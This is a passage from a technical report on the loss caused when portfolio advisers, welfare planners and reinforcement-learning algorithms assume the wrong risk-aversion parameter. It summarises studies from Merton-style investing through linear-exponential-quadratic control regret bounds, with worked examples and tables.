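| 2 | 75% | 1.125% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.125% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 6 | 25% | 0.125% |
| 8 | 18.75% | 0.28% |
| Infinite | 0% | 1.125% |

Assuming half the true risk aversion causes four times as large a loss as assuming twice the true value. It causes the same loss as keeping everything in the riskless asset, because the algorithm puts twice the best share in the risky asset, and at that share the extra risk cancels the whole benefit of the extra return.

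As γ̂ approaches zero, the share in the risky asset grows without limit, and so does the loss. A risk-neutral adviser would borrow as much as possible, so the loss depends on the borrowing limit. If the investor cannot borrow, the adviser puts everything into the risky asset. The loss is then 3.1% a year, and the certainty equivalent grows two percentage points a year more slowly than riskless savings. If the risky holding is capped at 150% of wealth, the loss is 10.1%, the same as for γ̂ = 1. With a cap of 200%, it is 21%.

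*Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (Balter and Schweizer, 2021) gives a formula for the growth rate an investor gets from a portfolio designed for someone else. Subtracting this rate from the best growth rate gives the loss above. The paper also shows that an investor is indifferent between two portfolios if the investor's γ is the harmonic mean of the γ values they were designed for. Since 4 is the harmonic mean of 3 and 6, an investor with γ = 4 loses as much when the assumed γ is 1 too low as when it is 2 too high, as the table shows.

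Balter and Schweizer find that if the aim is the best average growth of certainty equivalents, the right choice of γ is the arithmetic mean of the possible values, not a higher value. They apply the result mainly to groups of investors who share a portfolio, but note that it also covers an adviser who is uncertain about a single client.

Suppose half of a fund's clients have γ = 1 and half have γ = 10. The best common portfolio is the one designed for γ = 5.5. At the θ of 0.3 used above, the bold clients (γ = 1) lose 3% a year because 5.5 is too high for them, while the cautious clients (γ = 10) lose 0.3% because it is too low. The squared bracket in the loss formula is the same for both groups, but the factor θ²/2γ is ten times larger for the bold clients, who have more to gain from the risky asset.

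Personal portfolios would give these clients, on average, about three times as much growth above the riskless rate as the common one. Balter and Schweizer prove that this is the worst case for any group with risk aversion between 1 and 10. If the fund offers two well-chosen portfolios, personal ones give at most 1.37 times as much of this growth, and if it offers four, at most 1.09 times. Balter, Garcia and Schweizer, in *Clustering pension participants based on risk aversion seems sufficient for collective investment*, also conclude that a few groups are enough for almost optimal welfare. A few are enough because each additional portfolio reduces the remaining errors and, by the quadratic law, the loss falls faster than the errors do.

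### A pension with a limit on borrowing

Real investors add to their savings over time and face limits on borrowing, both of which change the loss. *The impact of uncertainty in risk preferences and risk capacities* (Balter, van den Goorbergh and Schweizer, 2023) simulated a pension saver from age 27 to age 67 in 10,000 market scenarios. The saver's true γ was 3, but the fund assumed a wrong value for the first 20 years and then switched to the right one. The risky asset had an expected return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the riskless rate was 1%, and the fund could invest up to 150% of the money already saved.

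The certainty equivalent of the final pension fell by at most 4% when the fund assumed too low a risk aversion, and by less than 3% when it assumed a value of 10. Without a borrowing limit, Merton's formula gives a loss of 1.5% a year for an assumed value of 1, or 26% over 20 years. For an assumed value of 10, it gives about 3.6% over 20 years, close to the simulated result. The borrowing limit therefore removed most of the loss from assuming too little risk aversion but made little difference to the loss from assuming too much.

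Assuming a lower γ at first works so well in this case because a young saver has little money in the account compared with the contributions still to come. Even the best strategy for γ = 3 reaches the limit in the early years, so assuming a lower value changes nothing at first. The later switch to the right value also helps. If the fund never invested in the risky asset, the saver would lose 13%.

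Other errors can add to the loss or reduce it. Balter and colleagues also considered a saver whose contributions stop after 20 years, for instance because of disability. If the fund had assumed too low a γ and counted on future contributions to absorb investment losses, the saver could lose a large part of the pension's value. If the fund overestimates both the saver's risk aversion and the future contributions, the two errors partly cancel out.

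### Which direction is worse

There is no general rule for whether it is worse to assume too much or too little risk aversion. In the one-step control problem and in Merton's problem, the score is exactly quadratic in the action, so the worse error is the one that moves the action further. In the control problem, the best action is −1/(2 − γ), which changes faster as γ rises, so when the true γ is 0.1, assuming 0.2 loses more than assuming 0. In Merton's problem, the best share of the risky asset is proportional to 1/γ, which changes faster as γ falls, so assuming too low a γ is worse than an equally large error in the other direction.

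For large errors, whether overestimating or underestimating risk aversion causes the greater loss can depend on the true γ, even within a single problem. In the one-step control problem, the lowest γ that a designer who is not risk-seeking can assume is 0 (risk neutrality), and the highest workable value is just under 1. If the true γ is 0.1, assuming the lowest value gives a loss of 0.0007 and assuming the highest gives 0.24. If the true γ is 0.9, the losses are 0.92 and 0.05. The two losses are equal when the true γ is 2/3, and assuming neutrality is worse only above that point.

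Limits on the action also affect the loss, as the pension simulations show. Balter and colleagues often found that losses grew more slowly when the fund overestimated risk aversion than when it underestimated it, but they state that this is not a general result and point to cases in which taking too little risk led to larger losses. Raising the expected return on the risky asset can produce such cases. They explain in a summary of the work that the borrowing limit then applies more often, and a cautious saver misses out on more.

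In practice, errors occur in both directions. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, cite evidence that people accept more risk in hypothetical questions than in real choices, so an automated adviser that relies on a questionnaire may assume too little risk aversion. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, expect clients to understate their risk aversion after the market has done well and to exaggerate it after the market has done badly.

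Pension funds may invest more cautiously than their members would like. Alserda, Dellaert and colleagues (2019), in *Individual pension risk preference elicitation and collective asset allocation with heterogeneity*, measured the risk preferences of 7,894 members of five Dutch pension plans, using choices between hypothetical lotteries scaled to each member's income. The plans' investments were safer than the members' answers implied, and the researchers estimated that this caused large welfare losses. The true losses would be smaller if the lottery questions made members seem more willing to take risks than they are.

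## When does a wrong value cost nothing, or even help?

A wrong value does no harm in the long run if the learner ends up with the same policy it would have chosen with the right value. When there are finitely many policies, whole ranges of values lead to the same policy. When data are scarce, a wrong value can even help, because some wrong goals are easier to learn than the right one.

### How far the value can move before the policy changes

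Marthe and colleagues study problems with finitely many situations and actions and a fixed number of steps, under the exponential criterion. They prove that only finitely many policies are ever best as γ varies, and that each is best on one or more intervals that end at breakpoints. If the true and assumed values of γ lie in the same interval, Δ is zero.

Their Theorem 4.3 gives a distance that γ can move in either direction without changing the best policy. It applies where a single policy is best, and it uses the gap between the best action and its alternatives. Suppose that in some situation, with n steps left, the agent takes a different action once and then returns to the best policy. The gap G is the resulting loss in score. If the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, the safe distance is the smallest value, over all situations, steps and alternative actions, of

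2G/n² if γ = 0, and γG/(2n) if γ > 0.

Both formulas come from limits on how fast scores can change. The total reward over n steps lies between −n and n, so its variance is at most n². Raising γ therefore lowers a policy's score by at most n²/2 per unit of γ, and a gap of G cannot close within a distance of 2G/n². The other formula comes from multiplying the scores by γ. The product γG shrinks by at most 2n per unit of γ, so it stays positive over a distance of γG/(2n). As long as every gap is positive, no change of action improves the policy, so it is still the best. The limit of n²/2 holds at any γ, so one can use the larger distance, which is the second when γ exceeds 4/n.

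For example, an agent might choose once between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. The gamble has a mean of 0.2, so at γ = 0 the gap is 0.2 and the safe distance is 0.4. The actual breakpoint is where 0.6e^(−γ) + 0.4e^γ = 1, which gives γ = log 1.5, or about 0.405. The theorem is almost exact here, but it is very conservative in longer problems. With ten steps left, the same gap guarantees a distance of only 0.004. The minimum also includes situations that the agent hardly ever reaches, where a different action would barely change the score.

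Δ rises in steps as γ̂ moves away from the true γ and crosses breakpoints. The two policies on either side of a breakpoint tie at that point, so the step is higher when the breakpoint is farther from the true value. In the earlier example with options A and B, the breakpoint is 1/12 and the loss from choosing B is 12 × (γ − 1/12), which is 0.20 for a true γ of 0.1 but only 0.02 for a true γ of 0.085. A breakpoint close to the true value is easy to cross by mistake, but crossing it adds little loss. With many policies, the steps are small and close together, and they add up to something like the quadratic law.

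Marthe and colleagues also show that if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, each breakpoint almost surely changes the policy in only one situation at one step. The loss from crossing a breakpoint is then small if the agent rarely reaches that situation.

A designer who is unsure of γ can therefore check whether the plausible range contains a breakpoint. The algorithm of Marthe and colleagues starts at γ = 0, moves by the safe distance and recalculates the gaps. Close to a breakpoint the safe distance shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm switches to small fixed steps. In one of their tests it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than an evenly spaced grid. Checking only the two ends of the range isn't enough, because the same policy can be best at both ends while another is best in between. The algorithm requires a known system, so a learner could apply it only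 to its current estimates.

### When every degree of risk aversion gives the same policy

Even a very large error can be harmless. In *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, Burgh and Melo (2026) study a planner who decides which people receive a treatment, such as job training or a college place. Their main risk measure is CVaR, applied to expected welfare across the population. At α = 0.25, the planner maximises the average welfare of the worst-off quarter.

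Burgh and Melo used data on 9,872 adults from an American job-training experiment. Only 22.1% had positive estimated gains from the training, and the planner's budget was enough to train half. Maximising average welfare and maximising CVaR at levels 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10 all led to the same rule, to train everyone who would gain and nobody else. Training someone who gains harms no one else, so it is the better choice under any score that rises with welfare. Risk aversion can affect the choice only if the planner has to trade one person's welfare against another's. When Burgh and Melo cut the budget to 10%, the risk-neutral rule and the rule for α = 0.25 gave different decisions for 8% of people, but the welfare of the worst-off quarter differed by only 0.005 on a logarithmic scale.

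Their data on college attendance gave a different result. Of the 3,010 men in the sample, 96% had positive estimated gains, so a planner with a budget for half of them had to choose. The table shows the average log hourly wage of the worst-off quarter under each rule.

| Rule designed for | Worst-off quarter | Loss if the true level is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare (risk-neutral) | 6.277 | 0.171 |
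| CVaR at 0.50 | 6.445 | 0.003 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | 6.448 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.10 | 6.445 | 0.003 |

Assuming risk neutrality costs this planner about 0.171, or roughly 16% of wages, while assuming either twice the right level of risk aversion or less than half of it costs almost nothing. The estimated gains are uncertain because they rely on a weak statistical link between living near a college and completing a degree, but all four rules use the same estimates.

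Burgh and Melo suggest two ways to tell in advance whether risk aversion will matter. It matters more if the gains are large compared with existing differences in welfare, and if the worst-off people gain most. In the college data, the larger gains were about five times the standard deviation of welfare without treatment, and people with low welfare tended to gain more. In the job-training data, the larger gains were about equal to that standard deviation, and the link between low welfare and larger gains was weaker.

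One policy has second-order stochastic dominance over another if its CVaR is at least as high at every level α. It then scores at least as well under the exponential criterion and a broad class of other risk-averse measures. A policy that dominates all the others is therefore a best choice for every risk-averse user, and finding it doesn't require knowing γ.

### The cost of learning the right measure

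So far the wrong value has been harmless because it leads to the same policy. If it does, it may also lead there faster.

Suppose a user cares about CVaR at α = 0.05 and a learner has to choose between two arms with normally distributed rewards. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by 0.2. The CVaR of each arm is its mean minus 2.06, so the arm with the higher mean also has the higher CVaR. A learner that aims at CVaR estimates it by averaging the lowest 5% of the rewards from each arm. In large samples, the variance of this estimate is

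Var(min(X − q, 0)) / (α²n),

where X is the reward, q is its 5% quantile and n is the number of observations. For a normal distribution, this is about 6.1 times the variance of the sample mean. The estimate is noisy because 95% of the rewards affect it only through the position of the quantile.

A learner that compares averages picks the better arm 97.5% of the time after trying each arm 192 times. One that compares estimates of CVaR is right only about 79% of the time after the same number of trials, and it needs about 1,170 trials of each arm to do as well. Comparing averages is the wrong goal for a user who cares about CVaR, but it therefore leads to lower regret even when regret is measured in CVaR. The advantage is greater for users whose CVaR covers a smaller share of the worst outcomes.

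| Level α | Variance of the CVaR estimate relative to the sample mean |
|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 21 |

The advantage comes from the arms' equal variances. A learner that knew the variances were equal could target CVaR and still compare only averages. One that knew only that the rewards were normal could estimate CVaR as the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, which would reduce the factor of 6.1 to about 3.1. Comparing averages is also fragile. If the arm with the higher mean had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the two arms would have almost the same CVaR, and if its standard deviation were any larger, the learner that compares averages would settle on the wrong arm.

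Burgh and Melo prove general bounds on regret. Their bound for CVaR at level α is 1/α times their bound for average welfare. Both bounds fall roughly like 1/√n, so getting the same guarantee takes about 1/α² times as much data, which is 16 times as much at α = 0.25 and 400 times at α = 0.05. These factors are far larger than the 2.0 and 6.1 for normal arms because the bound has to cover much less favourable distributions, and it may also be loose. For the exponential criterion, their factor is e^(2γR) if welfare lies between −R and R, so it grows exponentially with risk aversion.

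They also ran simulations with samples of 250 to 10,000 people, in which the planner could treat at most half the population. Regret fell towards zero for every criterion as samples grew, and at each sample size it was higher for planners who looked further into the tail. They measured each planner's regret by its own criterion, so these results show which goals are harder to learn, but not whether a risk-neutral planner would have served a risk-averse society better in small samples.

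In the same simulated population, a wrong goal does cause harm once everything is known. The best-off people gain most from treatment, so raising average welfare conflicts with helping the worst-off. The risk-neutral rule treats the better-off half and gives an average welfare of 2.73, while the rule for α = 0.25 treats people who are less well off and gives 2.18. Measured by CVaR, the second rule is better if the true level is below about 0.64 and worse above that. Assuming α = 0.25 when the planner is actually risk-neutral lowers average welfare by 0.55, while assuming neutrality when the true level is 0.25 lowers CVaR at that level by only about 0.11.

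The correct degree of risk aversion can also do harm if the model is wrong. In this population, treatment makes the poorest 9% worse off. One simulated planner had the right α of 0.25 but overestimated the gains from treatment because it ignored that people who expect to gain are more likely to seek treatment. This planner treated the poorest people, whom the risk-neutral rule did not treat, and reduced welfare at the first percentile from 1.02 to 0.84. Average welfare in the worst-off quarter was still higher under this planner than under the risk-neutral rule, at 1.33 against 1.25.

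### Many steps and rare events

The extra cost of learning can be much larger when decisions follow one another. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret analysis for the exponential criterion in problems with many steps and an unknown system. If each episode has H steps and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the regret bounds for their two algorithms contain the factor

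(e^(3u) − 1)/u, with u = γH².

The factor approaches 3 as γ goes to zero. With ten steps, it is about 19 for γ = 0.01 and about 650,000 for γ = 0.05. Regret can't exceed the total number of steps, so for γ = 0.05 the bound is uninformative for a run of realistic length. But Fei and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that some exponential dependence on γ and H is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret grows like the square root of time.

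Rare events are one reason a wrong value can do no harm. Suppose an episode of ten steps normally earns 10, but under one policy it earns nothing with a probability of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. This lowers the average reward by less than 0.0005, but it lowers the exponential score with γ = 1 by 0.69. A learner with the right γ should therefore avoid the policy, but it will typically need about 22,000 episodes to encounter the event. Until then, if it has no other source of information, it can do no better than a risk-neutral learner.

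### When the luck of the sample counts as risk

How fast a risk-averse learner can learn also depends on which uncertainty the user counts. In the newsvendor problem, a firm must order stock before it knows demand. In *Beyond Expected Profit*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) judge the firm's method by CVaR taken jointly over future demand and the past sample from which the firm learned. This makes sense for a retailer that uses the same method for many products, since some products will have misleading samples.

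The standard method, sample average approximation, chooses the order that would have scored best on past demand. Its worst-case regret goes to zero as the sample grows when only average profit matters, but not under the combined CVaR. Suppose each unit sold earns 9, each unsold unit costs 1, and the firm cares about the worst 5% of cases. Demand is 0 with probability 4.5% and 1 otherwise. Ordering nothing always earns zero. Ordering one unit loses 1 in 4.5% of cases and earns 9 in the rest, so the average over the worst 5% of cases is also zero, and both orders are optimal.

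The standard method orders one unit or none, depending on whether the share of zeros in the sample is below or above 4.5%. In a large sample, each happens about half the time. Across many products, the firm then has a loss of 1 in 2.25% of cases. The rest of the worst 5% are products it didn't order, which lose nothing, so the average loss in this tail is 0.45. Either order would have been fine if the firm had used it consistently, but a larger sample doesn't stop the switching. The effect resembles the exploration risk described by Sani and colleagues.

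In the worst case, the standard method does worse than ignoring the data. For the same costs and demand between 0 and 1, its worst-case regret was still above 1 with 10,000 observations, while a firm that always ordered one unit would have a worst-case regret of 1.

Besbes and Rieger repair the method by averaging several neighbouring values from the ranked list of past demands, which makes the order less sensitive to the sample. The worst-case regret of the repaired method falls like n^(−1/4), and they prove that no method has a faster worst-case rate. The rate is n^(−1/2) for a risk-neutral firm, which maximizes average profit. Cutting regret to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as much data for a risk-neutral firm and 10,000 times as much for a risk-averse one.

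Slower learning doesn't make risk neutrality a good assumption for this firm. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a risk-neutral firm orders 0.9 units and loses an average of 0.65 in the worst 5% of seasons. The best order under the true criterion is 0.045 units, which earns 0.20 in the worst 5%, so the misspecification loss is about 0.85 per season. By Besbes and Rieger's large-sample formulas, the standard method with the right α and 1,000 past observations would have a regret of only about 0.02. For smoothly distributed demand like this, regret falls like n^(−1/2) even under the combined CVaR, and the slower rate applies only to the worst case.

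### Risk-neutral algorithms that avoid risk

An algorithm that chooses by average reward alone can still avoid risk while it learns. A common example is ε-greedy, a bandit algorithm that usually plays the arm with the best average so far but, with a small probability ε, picks an arm at random. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) compared an arm whose reward is always 0 with one whose reward varies symmetrically around 0. Both arms have the same average, so a risk-neutral learner has no reason to prefer either. They proved that the probability of ε-greedy playing the safe arm approaches one if ε falls to zero slowly enough that exploration never stops.

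The cause is how the algorithm collects data. After a run of good luck, the risky arm has a positive average, so the algorithm keeps playing it and soon corrects the estimate. If bad luck makes the average negative, the algorithm tries the arm only when it explores, and the estimate can stay too low for a very long time. If ε were fixed at 0.1, the algorithm would try the risky arm in 95% of rounds when its average was positive and in 5% when it was negative. In the long run, the risky arm would have the better average only about 19% of the time. This share falls towards zero as ε does.

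The preference also appears when the means differ. In simulations from *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), ε-greedy still played a safe arm more than half the time after 1,000 rounds, although a riskier arm had a higher mean. The algorithm eventually finds the arm with the highest mean, so a risk-neutral ε-greedy learner in the example with options A and B would end up with B. But it might stay with the steadier A for longer than the averages justify, and each extra round with A avoids a loss of 0.20 for a user with γ = 0.1.

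This accidental caution does not replace setting γ correctly. Its strength depends on the exploration schedule and on chance results in early rounds, and it fades if the riskier arm has the higher average reward. It also affects risk-neutral users. For example, a lender that cares only about average repayment could turn away applicants from a group whose credit records are noisier, even if they repay as well as others. This is one of the harms that concern Haupt and Narayanan.

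Two proposed corrections aim to make the algorithm risk-neutral. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose the arm that produced it, so that payoffs from rarely chosen arms count for more. This restores neutrality between two arms if there is enough exploration, but in a simulation with a third, worse arm, the algorithm again favoured the safe arm. Dividing by the full probability, the usual way to remove bias from the estimates, overcorrected and made the algorithm favour the risky arm. The other correction adds a bonus to arms that the algorithm has seldom tried, as UCB1 does, and works for any number of arms if the bonus is large enough. Two algorithms that both maximise the average payoff can therefore treat risk differently while they learn.

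Deliberate caution can help a risk-neutral user too. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* compares Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model of the arms and acts on it, with a version that draws several and scores each arm by its average over the worst ones. A test with ten arms measured regret by average reward, so risk neutrality was the correct assumption. Versions that averaged over the worst 50% or 20% of plausible models still had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling. A version that used the worst 10% had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000.

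Caution about the model makes the learner explore less, which lowers regret early on but can leave it with a poor choice later. The best degree of caution also depends on how much harm mistakes do. In a second test, the learner crossed a slippery grid with holes in it. When each attempt to escape from a hole had only a 10% chance of success, the version that looked at the worst 1% of plausible models had the lowest regret of those tested. When the chance was 60% or 80%, the best version looked at the worst 20%, because falling into a hole did little harm and showed the learner how easy it was to get out.

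## What did the simulations of linear-quadratic control find?

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a wrong risk-aversion parameter, γ, affects a learner's regret. They simulated algorithms that learn to control an unknown linear system and compared the regret under right and wrong values of γ. In their main example, regret was much higher with the wrong values, and highest when the algorithms assumed risk neutrality. The comparison is missing from the first version of the paper, from June 2024, but appears in the revision that the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2025.

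### The control problem

The problem is the linear exponential-of-quadratic regulator (LEQR), which Jacobson solved in 1973 for a known system. The one-step control problem in an earlier section was its smallest case. In general, the state x_t is a list of n numbers, the control u_t is a list of m numbers, and an episode lasts T steps. The state changes according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,

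where w_t is normally distributed noise with variance 1 in each component. At every step the controller pays x_tᵀQx_t for being away from zero and u_tᵀRu_t for the control it uses. At the end it pays x_TᵀQ_T x_T, the terminal cost. The score of a policy is

J = (1/γ) log E exp(γ/2 × total cost),

and lower is better. Because of the factor ½, this is half the exponential score of the total cost with parameter γ/2. A γ of 0.1 in this model therefore corresponds to 0.05 in the formula at the start of the report.

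### Where γ enters the solution

If A and B are known, the best policy comes from a recursion that works backwards from the end of the episode. It starts with P_T = Q_T and repeats three steps for t = T − 1, …, 0:

P̃_{t+1} = (I − γP_{t+1})⁻¹ P_{t+1}

K_t = −(R + BᵀP̃_{t+1}B)⁻¹ BᵀP̃_{t+1}A

P_t = Q + K_tᵀRK_t + (A + BK_t)ᵀ P̃_{t+1} (A + BK_t).

The best control is u_t = K_t x_t, where the matrix K_t is called the gain. P_t measures how much a deviation from zero at step t adds to the score by the end of the episode.

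The risk-aversion parameter appears only in the first line. At γ = 0 that line gives P̃ = P, and the other two lines are the standard Riccati recursion for risk-neutral control. A positive γ makes P̃ larger than P, so the controller treats future deviations as more expensive than they are on average. The inflation comes from averaging over the noise. If the next state is a single number with mean μ and variance 1, then

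E exp(γPx²/2) = (1 − γP)^(−1/2) × exp(γP̃μ²/2), with P̃ = P/(1 − γP).

The average is finite only if γP is below 1, which is the breakdown condition from the earlier examples.

An example shows how much γ changes the gains. Let the state and the control be single numbers, with A = B = R = 1, Q = Q_T = 0.5 and three steps.

| γ in the recursion | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|
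| 0 | −0.488 | −0.455 | −0.333 |
| 0.05 | −0.504 | −0.467 | −0.339 |
| 0.1 | −0.521 | −0.480 | −0.345 |
| 0.2 | −0.558 | −0.508 | −0.357 |

The parameter matters most for the first control, because each backward step inflates a P that the previous steps have already raised.

Multiplying Q, R and Q_T by the same number has the same effect on the best controller as multiplying γ by that number. For example, measuring costs in cents instead of euros is equivalent to multiplying γ by 100. Xu and colleagues remark that this scaling does not change the best controller, but that is true only at γ = 0.

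### Greedy least squares

Xu and colleagues propose two algorithms for the case where A and B are unknown. The greedy algorithm starts with a guess at both matrices, uses the recursion to compute gains as if the guess were correct, and applies those gains for a block of episodes called an epoch. It then estimates A and B again and computes new gains for the next epoch, which is twice as long. In the simulations the first epoch lasted 500 episodes, so the next ones lasted 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000.

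To write down the least-squares estimate, let z_t be the list that contains x_t followed by u_t, and let m_l be the number of episodes in the epoch. Then

[A B]ᵀ ≈ (V + I/m_l)⁻¹ Y,

where V is the average over the episodes of Σ z_t z_tᵀ, and Y is the average of Σ z_t x_{t+1}ᵀ. The small term I/m_l ensures that the inverse exists, and it vanishes as epochs get longer. The algorithm uses only the data from the latest epoch. All episodes in an epoch have the same gains and the same starting state, so they are independent repetitions of one experiment, which simplifies the analysis.

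This algorithm does no deliberate exploration, so it can distinguish A from B only if the gains K_t vary enough within an episode. The exact requirement, called the identifiability condition, is that v = 0 is the only vector of n + m numbers that satisfies [I K_tᵀ]v = 0 at every step.

Xu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if A has full rank, B has full column rank, Q is positive definite and the terminal cost is zero. With no terminal cost, control at the last step can't reduce any later cost, so the last gain is zero and that step provides information only about A. B can then be identified using the earlier gains.

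### Least squares with fading noise

The second algorithm does not need the identifiability condition, because it adds random noise to every control. After each episode, it updates its estimates using all the data so far. The added noise has variance 1/√k in episode k, which is 1 in the first episode, 0.1 in episode 100 and 0.01 in episode 10,000.

Noise that fades more slowly raises the score more, but it also provides more information about B. Suppose the noise's variance fell like k^(−a). The noise itself would raise the score in proportion to its variance, adding about N^(1−a) over N episodes. The information about B would grow like k^(1−a), so the squared estimation error would fall like k^(a−1), and the resulting regret would add up to about N^a. The larger of the two totals is smallest at a = ½, where both are about √N.

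### The two theorems

Xu and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret is, with high probability, at most a constant times log N × log log N. They assume that the identifiability condition holds for both the true system and the initial guess, and that the first epoch is long enough.

To prove the bound, Xu and colleagues first use a concentration inequality to show that after an epoch of m episodes the error in A and B is about 1/√m. They then follow this error backwards through the recursion and show that the error in the gains is at most proportional to it. Finally, they show that the loss per episode is proportional to the square of the error in the gains. An epoch of m episodes relies on estimates from an epoch half as long, so each of its episodes loses about 2/m, and the whole epoch loses about the same amount however long it is. The total loss therefore grows with the number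 of epochs, which grows like log N. The extra factor log log N arises because the error bounds have to hold in all epochs at once.

The loss formula in the final part is approximate because it averages the squared differences between controls over ordinary noise, whereas the exponential criterion gives extra weight to noise that leads to high costs. In the one-dimensional example, starting from zero with a true γ of 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 0.00075 for the risk-neutral gains, and direct evaluation gives 0.00084. This changes the constant in the bound but not its growth with N, because the loss is still proportional to the squared error when errors are small.

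For the algorithm with added noise, the bound is √N times logarithmic factors. The proof uses the same steps, but the error in A and B falls only as k^(−1/4), and the noise adds to the loss. The theorem applies once N is at least 200 × (3(n + m) + log(4N/δ)), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With seven states, four controls and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 9,300 episodes.

The constants in both bounds grow exponentially with episode length, because the proof multiplies the error by a fixed factor at each backward step. They also grow exponentially with γ.

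Both theorems assume that the learner has the correct γ. The same γ appears in the recursion and in the score that defines regret, and neither algorithm lists it as an input. The theorems therefore do not bound the linear growth in regret that a wrong value can cause, so the paper's only evidence on wrong values comes from the simulations.

The simulations in the first version agreed with the theorems. Xu and colleagues used one random system with five states, five controls, ten steps and γ = 0.02, and averaged 30 runs of 500,000 episodes. The greedy algorithm's regret grew roughly like log N, and the regret of the algorithm with added noise grew roughly like √N.

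### The risk-neutral predecessor

The greedy algorithm extends earlier work on risk-neutral control. In *Logarithmic regret for episodic continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning*, Basei, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that controls a system in continuous time to minimise its average cost. Like the greedy algorithm, this learner alternates between estimating the system by least squares and acting as if the estimates were correct. They proved that its regret over M episodes is at most of order (ln M)(ln ln M), which they believed was the first such bound for a continuous-time system with unknown A and B.

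They attribute the low regret to a property they call self-exploration. In an episode of fixed length, the best gain changes over time, so a learner that follows it sees enough variation to identify the system without experimenting. In their setting, this works if and only if B has full column rank. A controller that runs forever without restarting has a constant best gain, and it cannot achieve logarithmic regret if both A and B are unknown.

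Basei and colleagues also analysed a practical version that observes the system only at discrete times and holds the control constant in between. This adds Σ 2^ℓ τ_ℓ² to the regret, where τ_ℓ is the time between observations used for update ℓ + 1. To keep this term logarithmic, τ_ℓ has to shrink by a factor of about √2 at each update.

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, running the greedy algorithm with γ = 0 corresponds to using this risk-neutral predecessor for a risk-averse user whose γ is 0.1. The predecessor's strong guarantee still holds for average cost, but that is not what the user wants to minimise.

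### The systems and settings

Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms on three systems.

| System | Origin | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a published test system from Dean, Mania and colleagues (2020) | Q and Q_T both 0.5 I; the published Q was 0.001 I |
| 2 | random, with seven states and four controls | random Q and R; Q_T is zero |
| 3 | a flying robot from Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020) | Q_T is zero; the published one had diagonal entries 1, 0.1, 2 and 0.1 |

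They changed the published costs to make the effect of the risk parameter γ easier to see. They say the effect is hard to see in System 1 when Q has small eigenvalues, and they give a similar reason for removing the terminal cost in System 3. Without a terminal cost, the last control is zero for any γ, so in a three-step episode γ can affect only the first two controls.

In the main comparison, episodes lasted three steps and the true γ was 0.1. Xu and colleagues ran each algorithm with assumed γ values of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and averaged the regret over 150 independent runs. Each run began with a guess at A and B whose entries were drawn from a uniform distribution. They do not give the starting state or the number of episodes in the text.

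For the separate test of episode length, Xu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.01 in System 1, 0.001 in System 2 and 0.005 in System 3. System 2 probably needed the smallest value because it is very unstable. Its matrix A has seven entries in each row, and the entries average 0.5, so without control some combinations of states grow about 3.5-fold at every step.

### The results

In System 1, Xu and colleagues found that the greedy algorithm's regret was "much worse" with a wrong γ than with the right one, particularly at γ = 0. They report similar results for the algorithm with added noise.

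They word their conclusions about the other systems more cautiously. For System 2, they conclude that using a wrong value, such as running a risk-neutral algorithm for a risk-averse agent, "can lead to greater regret". For System 3, they write that it "can cause poor performance". They present the results as curves, without a table, and do not give numbers for how much regret each wrong value added. The confidence intervals they describe are for runs with the correct γ.

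The simulations also showed that a better long-run guarantee does not always mean lower regret. The greedy algorithm, whose regret bound grows only like log N, did worse in System 1 than the algorithm with added noise. It keeps its random initial guess for the whole first epoch, while the other algorithm updates after every episode. Regret also increased with episode length, as the theorems suggest.

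### How large a loss the model implies

The recursion gives the misspecification loss for settings like these. The one-dimensional example above has the same state costs, episode length and true γ as the main comparison in System 1. If the state starts at zero, the best policy scores 1.213 per episode. The last column of the table shows the loss from each assumed γ once the learner knows the system. The middle column shows the corresponding regret per episode in the first epoch if the learner initially guesses 0.5 for both A and B, whose true values are 1.

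| Assumed γ̂ | Regret per episode with the initial guess | Regret per episode once the system is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.00084 |
| 0.05 | 0.214 | 0.00022 |
| 0.1 | 0.208 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.00103 |

An algorithm that assumes risk neutrality loses about 0.07% of the best score in the long run. Over 10,000 episodes the loss adds up to 8.4, roughly what the best policy scores in seven episodes. The system of Dean and colleagues has three weakly linked states, each of which behaves almost like the state in this example. The loss in System 1 should therefore be about three times as large in absolute terms and about the same as a percentage.

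In the long run, assuming 0.2 is slightly worse than assuming 0 for any starting state in the example. Xu and colleagues found the worst results at γ = 0, so their ranking may largely reflect the early episodes, when the estimates were still poor. In the example, the initial guess makes the controls too weak. A risk-neutral learner weakens them further, while one that assumes 0.2 strengthens them and does better than a learner with the right value. After 500 episodes, the risk-neutral learner is about 5.6 behind the learner with the right value. At its long-run rate of loss, it would take another 6,700 episodes to fall behind by the same amount again. An initial guess that made the controls too strong would have the opposite effect.

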